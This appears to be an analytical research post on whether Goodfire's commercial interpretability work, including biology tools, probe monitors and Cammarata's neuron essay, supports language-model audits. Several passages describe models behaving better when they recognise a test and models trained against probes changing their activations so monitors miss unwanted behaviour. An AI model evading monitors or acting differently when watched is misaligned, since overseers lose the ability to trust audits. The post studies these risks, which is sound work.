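Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) argues more broadly that there is a market for interpretability. Companies avoid AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot set limits on its errors. In some cases, such as mortgage assessments, the law prevents its use because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Amodei adds that models now predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving biologists much insight. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves. He also said Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, and thanked Tom McGrath of Goodfire for comments on a draft.

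The argument makes it plausible that interpretability can pay for itself, but it's less clear whether it would also pay for audits. A lender has to say which facts about an applicant led to a refusal, and it can often do that with a simpler model. Mortgage decisions hardly raise the audit question of whether the model has a goal it doesn't disclose. Amodei wants the equivalent of a brain scan, with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, but he thought it was too early for governments to mandate one because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. In his account, the law already creates demand for explained decisions but not yet for audits.

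### What Goodfire has published

The table sorts ten pieces of Goodfire's work by who they mainly serve. Some of the classifications are debatable, since a tool for reading a language model can be useful for science or safety.

| Work | Date | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders for two Llama models, free to download | January 2025 | Anyone studying language models |
| Features of Evo 2 | February 2025 | Science |
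| A method for splitting a network's parameters into simpler parts | June 2025 | Any interpretability research |
| Finding rare unwanted behaviours by amplifying the difference between models | August 2025 | Language-model safety |
| The family tree in Evo 2 | August 2025 | Science |
| Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease | By February 2026 | Science |
| Reading activations from a trillion-parameter model | February 2026 | Any interpretability research |
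| Whether autoencoders can capture curved representations | May 2026 | Any interpretability research |
| Monitoring whether a model recognises an evaluation | June 2026 | Language-model safety |
| A monitor built with Baseten | October 2026 | Language-model safety |

The list shows that the company has not abandoned language models for biology, although a count of publications is a poor measure of effort. The work on evaluations matters for audits because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Goodfire proposes to monitor this through logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word. The model computes logits just before it picks a word, so a monitor that reads them needs far less access than an autoencoder does.

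Outside researchers have used several of the shared tools. The clearest case of a Goodfire tool reaching an audit is the autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, which AuditBench gave to its auditing agent. Anyone can also browse the autoencoder's features on Neuronpedia. According to Goodfire's list of posts, the company released it on 10 January 2025, before it published anything on Evo 2 and when its only announced funding was the first 7 million dollars. Work on biology is therefore very unlikely to have paid for it. The method for splitting up parameters has users too. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites Goodfire's results from it among her reasons for doubting that language models pack many concepts into each neuron.

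The most expensive tool is probably the infrastructure for very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026) describes how the company's engineers read activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. An autoencoder for a model this large needs activations from billions of tokens, compared with tens of millions for a small model. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would take more than a year, so the engineers modified SGLang, a program that companies use to run large models quickly for many users at once.

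Such programs cut long texts into chunks and mix chunks from unrelated texts together, which makes it difficult to trace an activation to its source. The modified program copies each activation to a spare area of the chip's memory so that the model can keep running. A separate process then moves it to disk and works out which text and position it belongs to. One machine with eight processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could collect 3 billion activations in about six hours. These came from a single layer and took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire trained an autoencoder on them and used its features to change the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

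An auditor of a leading model would need something like this, and a small academic group could not easily build it. Venture capital also funds this sort of engineering more readily than research grants do. But the problem it solves comes from the size of language models, and work in biology neither raised that problem nor helped solve it. The post appeared 20 days after Goodfire announced its $150 million, so earlier money probably paid for most of the work.

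### Monitors that customers can check

Goodfire's commercial work on language models is easier to connect with safety. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in text handled by AI agents at the Japanese company Rakuten. The researchers trained the probes on SAE features from synthetic examples, and these probes transferred to real data much better than others did. They performed about as well as a language model that reads and judges the text, at a much lower cost.

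*The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), an interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, describes more mixed results. In some cases, classifiers trained on raw activations beat those trained on SAE features, including at detecting personal information, made-up facts and harmful intent. Both accounts can be right if SAE features help mainly when the training examples are synthetic and the real data look different. Goodfire could tell which classifiers worked better because a person can read a passage and see whether it contains someone's address.

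In October 2026, Goodfire reported that a probe-based monitor it had built with Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, caught 94% of bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of safe ones. Whether those rates are good depends on how rare bad sessions are and what happens to flagged sessions.

There is a useful comparison in McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a study that has a co-author from Goodfire. They trained probes on synthetic data to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a post on the same study, reports that the probes caught about 43% of such conversations when they could flag only 1% of the others. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that read the conversations caught about 55%, at roughly a million times the computing cost. Suppose,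 as an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad:

| Monitor | Bad sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Share of flagged sessions that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% caught, 8.7% of safe sessions flagged | 94 | 861 | 10% |
| 43% caught, 1% of safe sessions flagged | 43 | 99 | 30% |

The two monitors looked for different things in different data, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it does show why a company would not act on either one alone. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter and passing the suspicious cases to a language model, which did better than either method alone. With the figures in the first row, the more expensive language model would have to read fewer than one session in ten. The probes also improved quickly with labelled examples from the setting where they would be used. Their average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with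 32 examples and exceeded 0.97 with 256, higher than the Llama model's.

These are real contributions to safety, but they don't depend on biology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same kind of tool at Google, probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on its chatbot, Gemini. So a company without genomics customers had enough reason to develop them.

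The monitors' task is also easier than an audit's, because they detect facts about the text rather than dispositions of the model. Goodfire may one day build a monitor for hidden goals, but good results from its current monitors are weak evidence that it would work.

### Cammarata's essay on readable neurons

Goodfire's most discussed research of 2026 came from Nick Cammarata, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition (the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons).

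Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape they share. He also describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. A neuron comes to detect related things as training goes on, so its final range can look arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the earlier stages.

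Cammarata and his colleagues made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, they counted each sign, or pole, separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

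A second figure concerns GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates, according to the Hindustan Times, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The two figures measure different things. The 2023 project scored written labels by simulation, and a neuron with one main meaning can fail that test if its label is poor or its strength varies in ways the label doesn't capture. The AI tools that write and check the labels have also improved a great deal.

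Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, makes the same objection to anyone who sets the 1.7% beside the 90% for Qwen. He considers the work solid and important but overstated in places, and doesn't think it shows that researchers will soon solve interpretability. Nanda was less enthusiastic, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still have more than one meaning. He also told the Hindustan Times that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one for socks.

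Other researchers had similar doubts. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation.

Some of the warmest praise came from employees of OpenAI, one of whom expected people to remember the essay as a major moment in the history of science. Dean Ball, who also works there, was more careful in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), where he wrote that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the neurons and wrong about what follows. Their employer had an interest in Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026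 that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Goodfire's technical companion paper kept only the most active neurons at each token and switched off the rest. In one Qwen model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each of the chosen parts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. An outside test, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), has since complicated the claim. It allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, explaining a single token could still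 involve thousands of them.

Biology does not seem to have contributed to the result, which Cammarata bases on image models and language models. Investors who liked the scientific work may have helped to pay his salary, which would be a transfer of resources only in the weakest sense. The essay also weakens part of the evidence from biology. Most of the successes on DNA and protein models came from sparse autoencoders, which Cammarata thinks researchers adopted to solve a problem that mostly did not exist. If he is right, auditors have less need for the tool that biologists have done the most to test.

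He thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception, because every neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could mean. That would help auditors, since nobody has a reliable deception feature, although Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons would remain.

### Why the money may not reach audits

The main objection to the resource view is that customers pay for answers they can check. A drug developer can test a biomarker on new patients, and Rakuten can check whether a flagged passage contains a phone number. Someone who buys an audit that finds no problems can't tell whether it was thorough, so a careful auditor finds it hard to charge more than a careless one. A company that needs revenue will therefore move its best people to questions with checkable answers. This can happen without anyone intending it,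 and staff may still believe that audits are the point of the company. Reticular AI, a startup that Contrary Research lists among Goodfire's competitors, interprets only protein models, which shows that the commercial work can go on without safety work.

There are three good replies to this. First, financial auditors sell clean opinions that their clients' shareholders cannot verify, and they stay in business because the law requires audits and because their reputation suffers when a fraud comes to light. Both could become true of AI audits. Second, a company can spend money from checkable work on research that no customer has ordered. Goodfire says that it continues to invest in basic research, and the June 2026 work on evaluations may be an example. Third, Ho's hope that biology will serve as a testbed implies that researchers who work on questions they can check get better at those they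 cannot, because they learn how often their tools mislead them.

The size of the effect depends on how many auditors a company would have had without its scientific business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with such a business has 100 researchers, 10 of them on audits. If it would otherwise have had 40 researchers, 8 of them on audits, the business added two auditors, although the share of researchers on audits fell from 20% to 10%. If 15 of those 40 would have worked on audits, the business reduced the number of auditors by five. The public evidence does not show which case is closer to Goodfire's.

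Another worry is that understanding models better makes them more capable. Goodfire says it halved a language model's rate of made-up facts by using interpretability during reinforcement learning. This makes the model more honest in one respect and also more useful, which is why someone would pay for it. McGrath's February 2026 essay for Goodfire proposes steering training with continuous feedback from inside the model. A developer with that control could remove a bad goal or train a stronger model for the same money. Kendiukhov gave the risk of making models more capable as his reason for not working on language models. A defender of Goodfire could reply that developers will train stronger models anyway, so better control is an improvement.

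Using probes in training can also make a model harder to audit. If training rewards a model whenever a probe fails to detect some unwanted behaviour, the model may drop the behaviour, or it may keep the behaviour and change its activations so that the probe no longer detects it. An auditor who uses the same probe will get a clean result in both cases. A developer could avoid this by reserving some detectors for audits, but would lose whatever improvements those detectors could have brought in training. A customer who pays for a better model has little reason to accept that loss.

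Investors may also prefer design to auditing. In December 2024 Goodfire named auditing and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) among the most promising applications of its technology, citing its work with Haize Labs, a company that does such testing. In February 2026 neither of the two main uses it gave for its technology was auditing, though it included monitoring under design. In their interview, Deng and Bissell discuss further training of existing models as the first big commercial opportunity, with precise edits to remove flattery or the exploitation of flawed rewards. Auditors worry about these behaviours too, but they have to find them, while a customer who orders such an edit already knows about the behaviour.

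If OpenAI bought Goodfire, Goodfire's tools might be used on leading models sooner, with access that an outside company rarely gets. But Goodfire would then be examining its owner's products, and OpenAI's competitors might stop working with it.

More money would not guarantee better tools. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the first successes with autoencoders. The resulting maps of features generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful tasks such as detecting lies.

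### Evidence that would favour either side

Goodfire could settle part of the dispute by publishing the share of its revenue from scientific work and the share of its staff working on audits. Staff numbers are better evidence than mission statements or publication counts. If the number of people on audits rose with scientific revenue, that would support the resource view. If it stayed flat while the company doubled in size, the objection about checkable answers would look right.

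An outside team could tell us more by rerunning AuditBench and comparing auditors who have Goodfire's current tools with auditors who have only a chat window. The Llama autoencoder gave little benefit in AuditBench, but it dates from January 2025. If newer tools did well, the next step would be to find out who developed them and who funded the work. A tool that a genomics team built and an auditor later used would be the first clear case of money for biology supporting an audit.

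It also matters who can use the results. Goodfire released the Llama autoencoder publicly, and auditors used it. In its post on Kimi K2 Thinking, the company presents an autoencoder for a much larger model but doesn't mention releasing it. If Goodfire keeps its best tools for customers, its success in science may do little for outside auditors, however much it spends on its own safety work.

The strongest evidence for the resource view would be a customer who pays for a language model audit, accepts a result of "nothing found" with an honest estimate of what the audit could have missed, and then buys another audit.
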